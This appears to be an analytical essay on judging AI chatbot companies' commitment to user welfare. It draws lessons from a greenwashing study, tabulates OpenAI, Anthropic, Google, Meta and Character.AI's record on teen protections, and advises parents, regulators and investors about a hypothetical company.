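The study measured disclosure and emissions performance in standard deviations from the sector average. A company 1 above average on disclosure and 0.5 below average on emissions performance has a gap of 1.5. A positive gap means a company's disclosure is better than its performance, which the study treats as greenwashing.

Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki first took the disclosure score from CDP, which grades companies' climate reporting, then replaced it with an environmental score from the data provider LSEG and changed nothing else. The gaps calculated with the two scores had a correlation of only 0.54. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, this implies that about 64 of the 200 companies would count as greenwashing under one rating but not the other. The ratings themselves probably agree even less, because both sets of gaps include the same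 emissions data.

The apparent causes of greenwashing also depended on which scores were used. With CDP's scores, members of leading share indexes such as the FTSE 100 had gaps 0.78 wider than other companies, after allowing for the other factors in the model, but LSEG's scores gave a difference of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. An investor using CDP's scores would have become suspicious of index members on grounds that LSEG's scores didn't support.

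The one result that held under both ratings was that companies using more renewable energy had narrower gaps. This fits the theory that costlier actions are more informative. But the result is partly arithmetic, because buying renewable electricity directly lowers the emissions in the formula. The study also compares companies in a single year, so it can't establish what causes the gaps.

If a chatbot's welfare signals were combined into a single score, the ranking of companies could depend on how the signals were weighted. Suppose one company scores 9 out of 10 for its defaults and 2 for its published figures, while another scores 3 and 9. If defaults count for 70% of the total, the first company wins by 6.9 to 4.8. If published figures count for 70%, the second wins by 7.2 to 4.1. A parent might reasonably prefer the first weighting and a researcher the second, but neither could work out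 the separate scores from the total.

It is better to report each signal on its own line, with its date, likely cause, likelihood ratio range and the evidence that would change that range. A school that must decide yes or no before signing a contract can still publish these lines alongside its decision.

### What five companies have on record

The table shows the record as of late 2026. "Not researched" means that no search was done for that cell, so it can't count for or against the company.

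| Company | Defaults | Measured sacrifice | Published figures | Audits with data access | Binding commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teenage version of ChatGPT; testers found gaps | Withdrew GPT-4o after daily use fell to 0.1%, at little cost | Average teenage use; estimated share of users with signs of emotional attachment | Four embedded assessments, none on user welfare | Says it will "always" offer a way to avoid ads, with no stated penalty |
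| Anthropic | Not researched | No ads, at a rough cost of 0.5% of revenue; an estimate, not a measurement | Rates of potentially disempowering conversations | Not researched | Ad-free pledge, open to revision |
| Google | Gemini may not pose as a human or companion with younger users | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Meta | Announced a pause on AI characters for teenagers in January 2026 | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched for Meta AI | Court judgment on Instagram and Facebook; not researched for Meta AI |
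| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Teenage ban put an estimated 750,000 hours of use a day at risk | Average use of 70 to 80 minutes a day, reported by TIME | Not researched | Not researched; the chief executive expects to bring teenage chat back once it is safer |

The table can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI has an entry under every heading partly because testers and journalists have examined it so closely, so counting entries would reward it for that attention. Google's four cells are empty because of gaps in the search. A proper search that found nothing could count slightly against the company.

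The companies also sell different things. Character.AI offers companionship, while Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, so a ban on intimate conversation would cost them very different amounts. It is fairer to read down one column of the table and ask each company for whatever is missing.

### Acting on an uncertain verdict

A parent can act without deciding what a company's motives are. If the estimate for a company like Marlow runs from 28% to 83%, the parent should plan for its protections to fail sometimes, and that advice is much the same at either end of the range. It is useful to check whether the teenage settings are on and whether they still work after an update. Oberoi reported in November that Google's Family Link app let parents only allow or block Gemini, so a parent who would be comfortable with half an hour a day has to agree that limit with the child. Meta AI's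 list of topics may be most useful as a reason to start a conversation. If a child is already losing sleep or avoiding friends, the parent should step in without waiting for better evidence about the company.

Regulators have less reason to guess at motives, because they can write rules that apply to every company. A requirement to run holdout tests and publish the results would add little work for a company committed to user welfare if it already runs them, and would force a company that puts engagement first to reveal results it would rather hide. Rules that dictate a particular design are riskier while the evidence on dependence is thin, since a regulator can be as wrong as a company about what helps users.

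A regulator can also find out when a company began work on a protection, which outsiders can't. Engineers' proposals and test results are dated, so an investigator could learn whether Meta planned its pause on AI characters before the New Mexico trial approached, or when Google began work on its alerts. If the records showed that a company had started on a protection before facing any threat, a signal that now looks nearly worthless could become a strong one.

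A company's motives affect how much money an investor has at risk. Suppose legal claims over the next five years would cost Marlow $100 million if it is committed and $500 million if it puts engagement first. The expected cost is $388 million at a 28% chance that it is committed, and $168 million at 83%. The middle estimate of 66% gives $236 million, but an investor who relied on that figure alone would miss how much the expected cost depends on a few uncertain ratios. It would help to ask Marlow's managers what share of revenue comes from the heaviest 1% of users, and how much of that revenue would disappear under the laws taking effect in 2027.

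A company that puts engagement first may be a profitable investment for years if its users are slow to notice harm and legal action is slow to follow. An investor who wants to back only companies that treat users well should therefore ask for evidence about the users themselves, such as holdout results on sleep and regretted time, because low expected legal costs could just mean that nobody has sued yet.
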